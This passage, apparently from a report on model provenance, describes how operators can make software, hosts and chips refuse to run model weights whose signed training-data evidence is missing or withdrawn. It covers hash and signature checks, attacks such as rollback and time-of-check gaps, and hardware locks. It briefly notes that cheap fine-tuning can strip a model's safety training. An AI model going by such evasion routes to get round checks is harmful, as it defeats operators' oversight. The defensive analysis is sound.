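The checks described so far end with a person reading a result, but an operator can also set up the software that starts the model to refuse to load it if its evidence is missing or doesn't match. A newspaper company, for instance, might run the example model on its own machines and have promised its writers to use only models trained on licensed text. The company wants the check to work, so it has to guard against mistakes, damaged files and outsiders who tamper with them.

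### What a mismatch means when a model starts

The machine that runs the model can't compare the dataset with its hash. It doesn't hold the 8 TB of documents, and nobody can read the documents or their hash back out of the 14 GB of weights. It does have the weights and the signed manifest, so it can hash the weights and compare the result with the manifest. It can also look up the manifest's dataset root on a list of roots that the company has approved. A failure can therefore mean several things:

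- The signature is missing, invalid or from an unknown signer. The company doesn't know who made the claim about the data, so it can't rely on it.
- The weights have a different hash. They aren't the weights that the claim describes, perhaps because of a damaged download, a quantized copy without its own manifest, or an attacker.
- The dataset root isn't on the list. The weights are intact, but according to the signer they came from data that the company hasn't approved.

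Even if everything matches, the developer's claim about the data may be false. To guard against that, the company would have to demand one of the stronger forms of evidence described earlier, such as an attested training record.

In outline, the check looks like this:

```
manifest = read_manifest()
if not valid_signature(manifest, approved_signers):   stop
if manifest.model_and_version != requested_model:     stop

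files = read_once(manifest.file_names)
for f in files:
    if sha256(f.bytes) != manifest.hash[f.name]:      stop

if manifest.dataset_root not in approved_roots:       stop
load(files)
```

The signature check comes first because, until the signature verifies, anyone could have written the manifest. The version check on the next line stops an attack that Kliukovkin (2026) calls a rollback in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*. In this attack, someone who controls the storage replaces the model with an older one that the same developer signed, perhaps one with a known fault. The older model's signature and hashes all verify.

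The software reads only the files that the manifest lists, so it ignores any extra program an attacker has put in the folder. Looking up the dataset root takes almost no time, so the software could do it before hashing and save several seconds when the root is rejected.

### Checking before unpacking, and checking the right bytes

Loading a model can run code. Pickle, a common Python format for saved models, stores instructions for rebuilding objects, and an attacker can add instructions that start other programs. If the software checks the hash after loading such a file, the attacker's code has already run and may have disabled the check. Safetensors files can't carry such instructions, but they may still contain the wrong weights.

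The software must also load the same bytes that it checked. As with the data files in attested training, someone could swap the weight file after the software hashes it but before the software reopens it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, warn about this gap between hashing and loading, but their own sample loader has it. The loader reads and hashes the file, then opens the same path again to load the model. A safer loader reads the file into memory once, then hashes and unpacks that copy. If the model is too large for this, the operator can put the file somewhere no other program can write to, and only then start hashing.

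Restarts can also bypass the check. In the cluster software that Kliukovkin studied, a helper program downloads the model when a new copy of the service starts. If only the main program crashes and restarts, the helper doesn't run again, so the main program loads the files already on disk without another check.

### In the loading library

Putting the check in the code that loads the model is the simplest arrangement. Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, describes a Python library that does this for models saved with pickle or joblib, a similar format. When a developer saves a model, the library writes a manifest with the file's size, its SHA-256 hash and the versions of relevant software. When someone loads the model, the library works in this order:

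1. It reads the manifest and, if the company uses a secret key, authenticates it.
2. It confirms that the model file exists and has the recorded size.
3. It hashes the file and compares the result with the manifest.
4. It compares the installed software versions with the recorded ones.
5. It unpacks the model.

Dhekne tested eight ways of tampering, and each turned out as predicted. The library rejected an altered model file, an altered hash, a manifest signed with the wrong key, and an unsigned manifest when the company required a signed one. It accepted four others:

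- Someone replaces both the model and its unsigned manifest.
- Someone edits the description of the model in an unsigned manifest.
- Someone who has the secret key signs a different model.
- Someone puts back an older model with its valid manifest.

The library can't tell which of the people who share the key signed a model, because anyone who can check a signature with the key can also make one. The public-key signatures described earlier avoid this. The library's manifest has no field for a dataset hash, but a developer could put the root in the extra information it accepts. If the manifest isn't signed with a key, someone could change the root as easily as the description. The newspaper company would also have to write its own code to compare the root with its approved list.

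A library protects only the programs that use it. An engineer who loads the same file with Python's own pickle command skips every check, and may not know that the company has any.

### Before deployment

The company can also check a model once, before anyone uses it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate between the outside world and the company's trusted systems. The developer signs claims about the model, including the names and hashes of its datasets and how it sampled them. Each claim contains the hash of the model file, so nobody can attach it to another model. The gate verifies the claims, scans the files for dangerous code, then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records the reasons.

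In their worked example, a team downloads a model from a public site to fine-tune it. The model is unsigned and comes in a format that can run code while loading. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing, so the team can ask the publisher for a signature or convert the file to a safer format. The company can also load the model on an isolated machine and watch what it does. If the model tries to contact an outside server, the gate blocks it.

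Quarantine suits an unknown dataset root well, because the model isn't in use yet and someone has time to find out what the root refers to. There is much less time if someone first notices the unknown root while a crashed service is restarting. A check before deployment can't detect later changes to the model file, so the company still needs to compare the weight hash at each start.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a position paper and reports no measurements. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how much delay the gate adds, how often it flags harmless models, and how often staff ask for exceptions.

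### When the cluster starts the model

Companies with many machines usually use Kubernetes to start their programs. Kubernetes runs each program in a container, which packages the program with the other software it needs. Before starting a container, Kubernetes can pass the request to an admission controller, which checks it against the company's rules and can refuse it. Kliukovkin studied how this works in KServe, a widely used platform for running models on Kubernetes.

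Where the hash can be checked depends on how the weights reach the machine. If the weights are packed into a container image, the request can name the image by its hash. The admission controller can approve that hash, and Kubernetes then fetches exactly those bytes. More often, the request contains only an address in online storage, and a helper program downloads whatever is there after the admission controller has made its decision. The file can change in between, so the helper has to do the hashing.

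Kliukovkin has proposed adding such a check to KServe. The company's settings would contain the expected hash, the accepted signer or both, and the model wouldn't start if the download didn't match. Anyone who can edit those settings can remove the check. The proposed check also doesn't look up the dataset root, so the newspaper company would have to add that step.

In July 2026 the proposal was still under review, and Kliukovkin described enforcement of signatures on downloaded models as manual. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* instructs the customer to install a tool, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run a command to compare them. IBM gives similar instructions for its Granite models and calls the feature experimental. The model still loads if the customer skips the command.

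Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents an add-on that automatically runs a verification step before the main program. Kliukovkin objects that it checks files already on the disk and doesn't account for KServe's downloads or settings. KitOps' *Deploying a ModelKit to Kubernetes with the Kit Init Container* describes a start-up program that fetches a packaged model, verifies its signature and then unpacks it. Verifying before unpacking is the right order, but the verification is optional.

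### On the GPU

The checks described so far run on the main processor, which then passes the weights to the GPU. Spoczynski and Melara point out that an attacker with access to the GPU's memory, or to its connection to the main processor, could alter the weights after the check. Some systems save time by copying weights directly from storage to the GPU, so a check on the main processor would need a separate copy.

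*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) instead hashes the weights in GPU memory. Each GPU thread hashes a block of 8,192 bytes, and the GPU combines the results in a Merkle tree. The example model would have about 1.7 million blocks, and the GPU can hash thousands of them at once. The weights are scattered around the memory, and copying them into one contiguous region doubles the memory needed, which means an extra 8.6 GB for GPT2-XL. Using a table of the location of each thread's block reduces the extra memory to 54 MB.

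On the main processor, hashing GPT2-XL took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. The version with the table was 11 to 269 times as fast across the models and hash functions tested. The gain for SHA-256 was smaller, because modern processors have special instructions for it. It reached about 30 times on a workstation GPU and 52 times on an A100 data-centre GPU. Four types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical hashes. Sentry doesn't yet run on other makers' GPUs.

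The GPU check has four drawbacks for the newspaper company. It produces a Merkle root instead of the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash, so the developer has to include that root in the manifest as well. It covers only the weights, so the main processor still has to check the tokenizer, the chat template and the code. It happens after the software has unpacked the file, which is too late if the file is a pickle that runs malicious code. Finally, software that quantizes the weights while loading them would change the hash and cause a false refusal.

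Spoczynski and Melara are developing a similar check for Intel's GPUs. They claim it reduces the time to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. They also want the hardware to sign a record that the check took place. Their current software doesn't provide this record, which depends on a future connection between Intel's protected virtual machines and GPUs.

### How much time the check adds

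On one processor core, hashing the example model's weights adds the seven seconds calculated earlier to each start. Published figures for other arrangements vary widely:

| Arrangement | Time added for 14 GB | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One core at 2 GB per second | 7 seconds | Calculation |
| Dhekne's library | About 43 seconds | Projected from a 1 GiB file, which took 3.3 seconds |
| Hashing after the download | 13 seconds | Measured by Kliukovkin |
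| Hashing during the download | 0.1 seconds | Measured by Kliukovkin |
| Signing library | 1.8 seconds | Reported by Sigstore for falcon-7b, a 14 GB model |
| SHA-256 on an A100 GPU | About 0.13 seconds | The 7 seconds above, divided by Gan and Ghodsi's best speed-up |

Sigstore's figure amounts to almost 8 GB per second, which suggests that several cores shared the work. Dhekne's library reads the file in order at about 307 MiB per second.

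Kliukovkin's measurements show that when a file is hashed can matter more than how fast it is hashed. The 14 GB file took 190 seconds to download, and the processor could hash each piece while waiting for the next. Hashing in a separate pass after the download added 7% for that file and 53%, or about 20 minutes, for a 140 GB file. The test machine had 32 GB of memory, so it could keep much of the smaller file in memory after the download, but it had to read the larger one from disk again. These times exclude verifying the signature, which Kliukovkin didn't measure.

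A company can't hash a model during the download if the model is already on the machine. Kubernetes keeps container images on the machine, and a model packed into one was ready to answer in 11.4 seconds on later starts. Seven seconds of hashing would make that start about 60% longer. The company could instead rely on the hash that Kubernetes checked when it first fetched the image, but then it wouldn't notice if someone altered the copy on the machine. GPU hashing is most useful here because it adds so little time that the company can check the model at every start.

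### Stop or warn

When a check fails, software can refuse to load the model, or it can show a warning and load it anyway. In Dhekne's library, a wrong file hash always stops normal loading, whereas a changed software version only causes a warning unless the user chooses otherwise. This makes sense because a new library version is often harmless, but there is no good reason to load weights that differ from the signed ones without finding out why.

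Kliukovkin's proposal lets the company choose whether every failure stops the model from loading or only causes a warning. The strict mode stops the model even if the signature is missing or the verification program crashes. If a missing signature caused only a warning, an attacker could replace the model and delete its signature, and the replacement would load. Kliukovkin regards the warning mode as a temporary aid for companies that still have unsigned models, and says it provides no protection.

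Strict checking also lets an attacker who can write to the storage prevent the service from starting by damaging one byte of the model. Kliukovkin accepts this risk because the attacker could otherwise make the company serve a model of the attacker's choice. Keeping a second verified copy in separate storage would limit the disruption.

Stopping a model that is already running cuts off its users at once. Sigstore's add-on, the *model validation operator*, can repeat its check at set intervals. If a later check fails, it logs the error and leaves its container running, but reports that it is no longer ready. Kubernetes normally stops sending new requests to a service in that state. An engineer can then examine the machine before restarting it.

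### Expired keys

The software must check that the certificate was valid when the public log recorded the signature. If it instead required the certificate to be valid today, it would refuse an unchanged model once the certificate expired. With Sigstore's short-lived certificates, that would happen almost immediately after signing.

If the developer used an ordinary certificate and no log, the software can't check whether the developer signed before or after the certificate expired. The company can avoid this problem by adding its own signature when a model passes the gate before deployment. The software then needs to verify only the company's signature at each start, and the company can renew its own key without asking the developer.

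A stolen key is more serious than an expired one. The company should refuse any signature the log recorded after the theft, and re-examine models signed shortly before it, since the developer may have noticed the theft late. Machines without an internet connection can't consult a public log, so Kliukovkin suggests that they use a private list of trusted keys and certificates, which someone has to keep up to date.

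### Withdrawn datasets

Suppose the newspaper company learns that a dataset on its approved list contains pirated novels. It removes the dataset's root from the list, and a model whose manifest lists that root will no longer start. But copies already running keep running until someone restarts them, perhaps for months. The company therefore needs a record of which models are running and which roots their manifests list, so that it can stop the affected ones.

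Models derived from the withdrawn data are easy to miss. A fine-tuned model's own manifest may name only the fine-tuning data, so the software has to follow the chain of manifests back to the base model and look up every root on the way.

An update to the list can also block a model whose data claim is true. If the publisher of a dataset removes ten documents, the new version has a new root, but the company's existing model is still bound to the old one. An administrator who replaces the old root on the list, instead of adding the new one, unintentionally stops the model from loading. The company can't tell from the hash whether the ten documents are a reason to withdraw the model, so it has to decide that separately.

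### False refusals and emergency overrides

Most refusals will probably have ordinary causes rather than attacks. IBM instructs users to download the large weight files completely, because git may at first fetch only small placeholders. Users also mustn't add, remove or change any file in the folder, so even a note that a colleague saved there would make verification fail. In Kliukovkin's tests, Kubernetes repeatedly shut down the program downloading the 140 GB model for using too much memory, until he quadrupled its memory limit. In strict mode, such a failure would also keep the model from starting.

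A small rate of false refusals can make real ones hard to recognize. Suppose a company starts 1,000 copies of its models every day and the check wrongly refuses 0.5% of them, which is five a day, or about 1,800 a year. If someone tampers with a model once that year, the staff who see the refusal will have good reason to assume it is another false one. If false refusals keep waking staff at night, somebody is also likely to switch the check off and may not turn it back on.

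Reducing false refusals is therefore part of the security work. Dhekne's library, for example, ignores software unrelated to the model. In 14 tests, it reported the relevant change in all ten that had one and reported nothing in the other four, even when six unrelated packages had changed. However, it covers only a fixed set of packages, which doesn't include PyTorch, the library many language models run on. A company can also run a new check in warning mode for a few weeks, fix the causes of false alarms, and switch to strict mode on a date set in advance.

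An error message that gives the specific reason for the refusal is also more useful to the engineer on duty than "verification failed." A message such as "the tokenizer file differs from the manifest" or "dataset root 7af3… left the approved list on 3 March" lets her decide whether to download the file again or consult a lawyer.

Some emergencies will still need an override. If the software blocks a hospital's model because an approval lapsed overnight, waiting until Monday may do more harm than running the model. The hospital should first try the last version that passed, if that version is still approved. If there is none, two people could sign an exception that lists the weight hash, gives a reason and expires after 24 hours. The software would still hash the weights, so the exception would allow only that model to load. An unexplained difference in the weights should not qualify for an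 exception, because nobody would know what the model is.

Kliukovkin's proposal allows exceptions by letting a team have its own rules, but only an administrator of the whole cluster can set them. Otherwise a team in a hurry could weaken its own check.

A disabled check looks the same from the outside as one that always passes. Kliukovkin found a related fault in KServe's test system, which could run its tests before the platform had fully started and so might report success without testing anything. The newspaper company can detect a disabled check by changing one byte in a spare copy of the model every week and confirming that the copy won't load.

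## Refusing to run when the operator wants to evade the check

The newspaper company in the earlier example wanted its software to reject a model with the wrong evidence. Now suppose a court finds that the example model was trained on the 50 million pirated documents, and everyone removes the model's dataset root from their approved lists. A second company has a copy of the weights and its own machine, and it wants to keep selling access to the model, so it won't install software that would stop it.

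### Why an operator can remove a check in the code

Running a model is arithmetic. A model with a single weight of 3.8 multiplies the input 2 by 3.8 to get 7.6, as any calculator can. The example model needs about 14 billion multiplications and additions per token, but each one is just as simple. An operator who has the weights in readable form, knows how the network connects them and controls the machine can do this arithmetic with software that contains no check.

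An operator can avoid the check without tampering with it by loading the model with different software. The developer's loader may verify every signature and hash every file, but those checks run only if the operator uses that loader. llama.cpp, for example, runs models from many developers without those developers' own code.

The developer could try to train the check into the weights, so that the model answers only if the prompt contains a certain code. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites evidence that further training easily removes such behavior. Qi and others showed that training on ten examples, for less than $0.20, can be enough to undo a model's safety training. They tested refusals of harmful requests, but there is no obvious reason a trained code requirement would last longer. One leaked code would also unlock every copy of the model.

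To stop an unwilling operator, someone else has to withhold either the readable weights or a machine that can run them.

### Refusal by the hosting company

Many operators rent their machines. For their proposed data trust, Chan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the company renting out the machines should do the refusing:

1. The trust checks the developer's training record, using Proof-of-Learning.
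2. If the record passes, the trust sends the hash of the final weights to the hosting company.
3. When the developer sets up its service, the host hashes the weights and compares the two values.
4. If they differ, the host refuses to deploy the model and notifies the trust, which starts regulatory action.

The approval comes from the trust, so a developer under suspicion can't certify itself. But the approval is only as reliable as the check in the first step, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that Proof-of-Learning has no formal security guarantee when the verifier tests only some of the checkpoints. They also assume that the host is trustworthy, although it may lose a paying customer by refusing. They concede that the method doesn't work if the developer uses its own hardware, as some of the largest developers do.

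The host also has to accept only approved hashes, because a list of banned hashes is nearly useless. Quantizing the model, or changing one weight too slightly to affect any answer, produces a new hash. Accepting only approved hashes is reasonable for developers who have signed a contract with the trust, the case Chan and colleagues had in mind. If hosts applied the rule to everyone, a student couldn't run a homemade model on a rented machine until somebody had certified it. Hosts would also have to control or inspect what customers load onto machines that customers now manage themselves.

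If readable weights leak, the hosts in the scheme will still refuse to run them, but nobody else is required to refuse. The example model runs on an ordinary laptop once it is quantized to four bits per weight.

### Releasing a key only to approved software

The developer can instead distribute the weights in encrypted form and let a key service decide which machines can decrypt them. Microsoft's Azure cloud already offers a key service of this kind. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* describes the procedure:

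1. The owner of a key stores it in a hardware-protected vault, together with a policy that states when the vault may release it.
2. A program starts in a trusted execution environment and requests an attestation.
3. Microsoft's attestation service checks the evidence from the processor and issues a token that describes the environment.
4. The vault compares the token with the policy, and releases the key only if they match.

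The sample policy requires the program to run in a virtual machine that is protected by AMD's isolation technology and complies with Azure's rules. A developer protecting a model should also name the approved program in the policy, because an authorised user could otherwise run a different program that copies the decrypted weights elsewhere.

According to the same page, the vault accepts tokens only from Microsoft's own attestation service. Another Microsoft page, *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar*, indicates that other services may work if their tokens have the right format. This matters to anyone who doesn't want the same company to run the machine, judge the evidence and hold the key.

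Google has a similar system, Confidential Space. Its *Securing ML models and Intellectual Property using Confidential Space* shows how one company can let another run its model without trusting the other company with the weights. For models that run on GPUs, NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a reference design in which the evidence covers the main processor, the GPU and the program. Each request for evidence includes a fresh random number, as with signed receipts. The weights become readable only in protected memory.

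None of these documents lists a training certificate among the conditions for releasing a key. Adding this condition wouldn't require new hardware, because each key can belong to a single encrypted model. The key service could check the model's training record once, before accepting the key. The approved program would then decrypt the weights, hash them, and stop if the hash differed from the one in the training record. Without the hash comparison, a developer could get approval for one set of weights and encrypt another. If the certificate later proves false, the service can stop releasing the key, though copies already running would keep it until they restart or the program has to request the key again.

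An operator who owns the machine can also physically tamper with it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks, side channels and a compromised administrator of the key service. Key release is therefore more convincing in a rented data centre, where the operator never touches the hardware, than on the operator's own premises.

In *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023), the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security demonstrated an approach to the harder case, in which the operator wants to evade the check. A borrower ran a leased model on its own machine, inside an Intel SGX enclave, while the model's owner measured its use and could switch it off. The two organizations said the demonstration wasn't necessarily deployable, because it ran on ordinary processors and still needed protection against some hardware attacks.

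### When the developer is the suspect

In NVIDIA's design, the model's provider encrypts the weights and writes the release policy. This protects the provider from the operator but does not restrain the provider, who still has the readable weights. A developer that trained on pirated books could ignore the key service and run its own copy.

Binding the developer as well requires that the weights never be readable outside protected hardware, even during training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this "model locking". The chips encrypt the weights as they train them, and an oversight body decides whether to release the decryption key. The developer can train and test the model on these chips but can't move readable weights elsewhere. If the chips also produced an attested training record like the one described earlier, the oversight body could refuse the key unless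 the record listed an approved dataset root.

Locking has to be in place before training starts, so it can't help with models that already exist. A government would also have to require large training runs to use these chips. According to the proposal itself, locking doesn't prevent misuse within the developer's organisation.

### Processors that run only approved models

A processor can't determine from the numbers passing through it whether a model was trained on pirated books. It needs a signed record or licence from elsewhere, and several proposals from 2025 and 2026 describe how it might check one.

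*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. During training, this "guarantee processor" would sign receipts containing hashes of the data. It could then refuse to run a model without receipts that trace back to approved datasets. It could also encrypt the weights so that only other approved chips can read them. If someone tampered with the case, the device would erase its secret keys. Petrie and colleagues call these mechanisms rough sketches and aren't confident that all of them are practical.

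*Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a licence that specifies one model, a limit on its use and a period of validity. The chip checks the licence's signature and counts the use offline. People still have to decide separately whether to license the model, and everyone has to trust whoever holds the signing key.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie proposes a way to make such a lock hard to remove. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, each control a simple but essential part of the chip's work. A block operates as follows:

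1. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to a licensing authority.
2. The authority signs a licence for that number.
3. The block verifies the signature and adds to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops its part of the chip.

The allowance also returns to zero when the power goes off. Petrie doesn't use an "off" signal, because an owner could prevent it from reaching the chip. By his estimate, 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the calculations they control. However, the licence permits a fixed number of operations, whichever model performs them. To enforce a rule about training data, the authority would have to either withhold licences from an operator's whole machine or also rely on a guarantee processor that can identify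 the model.

Switching off a chip also stops every other program on it. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose slowing the chip down instead, for example by restricting its fast internal memory. In simulations of an A100, cutting such a resource to one eighth reduced performance by up to 80%. They leave others to decide when to slow a chip down.

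### How close these processors are

Some building blocks exist, such as trusted execution environments and chips that start only with signed firmware, but enforcement is much less advanced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, but Ma and Forzani point out that the enforcement mechanisms in such surveys remain largely policy proposals. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that safeguards built into chips can be evaded until research makes substantial progress.

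Even a finished design would take years to spread. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate 1 to 4 years to change all the leading chips and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older ones to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer begins work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives shorter estimates of 2 to 5 years for new chips, or 1 to 3 years for adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof case to existing ones.

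Both estimates concern large-scale computing. An old graphics card that is useless for training the most advanced models may still run the 7-billion-parameter example well. Petrie and colleagues accept that determined people will always find some chips outside the scheme. They think the scheme could still cover widespread use of the most advanced models, but only if those models never leave approved chips in readable form.

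### Weights that work only with a secret key

Some designs are meant to work without special hardware by making the weights useless to anyone who lacks a secret key. One way is to scramble the order of the units in a layer. Suppose two units produce the values 2 and 7, and the next layer multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 1. The correct result is 10 × 2 + 1 × 7 = 27. If the developer swaps the two units but leaves the next layer unchanged, the result is 10 × 7 + 1 × 2 = 72. The key is a record of the swap, and software that has it can restore the correct order. A layer with thousands of units has too many possible orders for anyone to try them all.

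When an honest customer uses the key, the software restores the correct order, or does something equivalent in memory, and whoever controls the machine can save the result as an ordinary weight file. Hiding the key from that person requires a trusted execution environment, which makes the design another form of key release. Someone without the key might also get the scrambled model working again by training it further, which could cost much less than training a new one.

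### Hiding the check in an obfuscated program

The developer could instead combine the weights and the check into one program that nobody can take apart. Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still works but is hard to understand. Ideally, someone who has the code could learn no more from it than from giving the program inputs and reading its outputs.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no method can achieve this for every program. Their argument uses two programs that share long random secrets, a and b:

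- Program C outputs b if its input is a, and 0 otherwise.
- Program D takes another program as input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b.

Someone who can only send inputs to C will almost certainly never guess a, so C looks like a program that always outputs 0. But someone who has C's code can run D on it and get 1, which shows that C doesn't always output 0. Obfuscating C doesn't prevent this, because the obfuscated version must still turn a into b. Barak and colleagues then combine C and D into a single program that no method can obfuscate ideally.

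The proof rules out a method that can obfuscate every program, but not methods for particular programs. Under suitable assumptions, cryptographers can hide a simple password check, for example. The proof also doesn't rule out a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of equal size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell which of them the obfuscated version came from. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2020 how to achieve this under well-studied assumptions, but the known methods are far too slow for a program with billions of weights. The definition also doesn't guarantee that a check is impossible to remove, because it covers only programs with the same outputs, and a model with the check gives different outputs from one without it.

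Even ideal obfuscation would not stop an operator from using a withdrawn certificate. All the program's information about the outside world comes from the operator, who could supply last year's certificate and set the clock back. Detecting this requires both a fresh message from an outside party and hardware that prevents the operator from restarting a saved copy of the program. An operator could also collect the program's answers and train an unrestricted model to imitate them.

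### After a leak

All these designs have the same difficulty with weights that become readable outside their control, whether through theft, a hardware attack or deliberate publication.

| Design | Who can certify the model if the developer is the suspect | If readable weights leak |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the host | A data trust or regulator that checks the training | Hosts in the scheme refuse; other hosts and private machines can run them |
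| Key release | An independent key service, but only locked training stops the developer from using its own copy | Nobody needs the key |
| Approved processors | The body that sets the rules, using records signed during training | Older and unapproved chips can run them |
| Secret key or obfuscation | An outside party, if it prepares the protected model itself | Nobody needs the key or the protected program |

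The same applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download. If the developer published the example model before the court's decision, a later certificate or key policy cannot recall the copies already downloaded. A regulator could still act against the larger services that use the model.

Baker and colleagues describe ways to look for evasion that don't depend on the operator's software, such as whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. These can reveal that a company is running a forbidden model, but a court or regulator then has to stop it.

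### Benefits and objections

Refusal by the main hosts could help the novelist even if some people run the model at home. A service with millions of users needs a large data centre, which is hard to hide. Encryption also protects developers from theft, which gives them a commercial reason to adopt it. But a court can already order a known company to stop, so enforced refusal would add most against operators who are anonymous or abroad. Those operators are also the most likely to use machines outside the scheme.

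The most serious objection is that a system able to block models trained on stolen books can block others too. A government could refuse to renew the licence of a newspaper that criticises it, citing a dataset violation. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules could easily gain great power over how people use the chips. They suggest requiring several states to approve each rule. Baker and colleagues likewise recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action. This makes abuse by one government harder, but a newspaper has little protection if the governments agree. Petrie and colleagues also describe chips that only produce evidence and never refuse to run, which would avoid this danger but leave enforcement to courts and regulators.

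Locked weights would also end much of the independent research described earlier. Liu and Tsai could rebuild quantized models only because they had the originals, and a verifier needs a copy of the certified weights to check a service's answers against them. An auditor might get access inside a protected environment, but someone would have to approve the auditor and the tests.

Gomes argues that restrictions on open weights hurt poorer countries most. He cites a survey that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had regions with GPUs. Elsewhere, downloading a small model may be the only alternative to sending data abroad. If restrictions prevent that, Gomes expects people to turn to unsupervised tools and to providers beyond Western regulation. He favours building checks into the hardware and distributing the weights widely. But anyone who can read the weights can also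 run them on chips without those checks, so his compromise can't ensure that every operator obeys the checks.

Finally, a fault in the key service can stop models that comply with every rule. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If a company starts 1,000 copies of its models a day, spread evenly, about 365 starts a year would fail. Making approvals last longer helps, but it delays withdrawal. If approvals last three months, an outage hardly matters, but a model may run for three months after losing its certificate. With daily approvals, withdrawal takes effect within a day, but a two-day outage stops every model.

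Losing the key would be worse than an outage, because it would permanently make the encrypted weights unreadable and, in Petrie's design, disable every chip that depends on the key. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and requiring several parties to act together to use the key. Separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage if one key were stolen.
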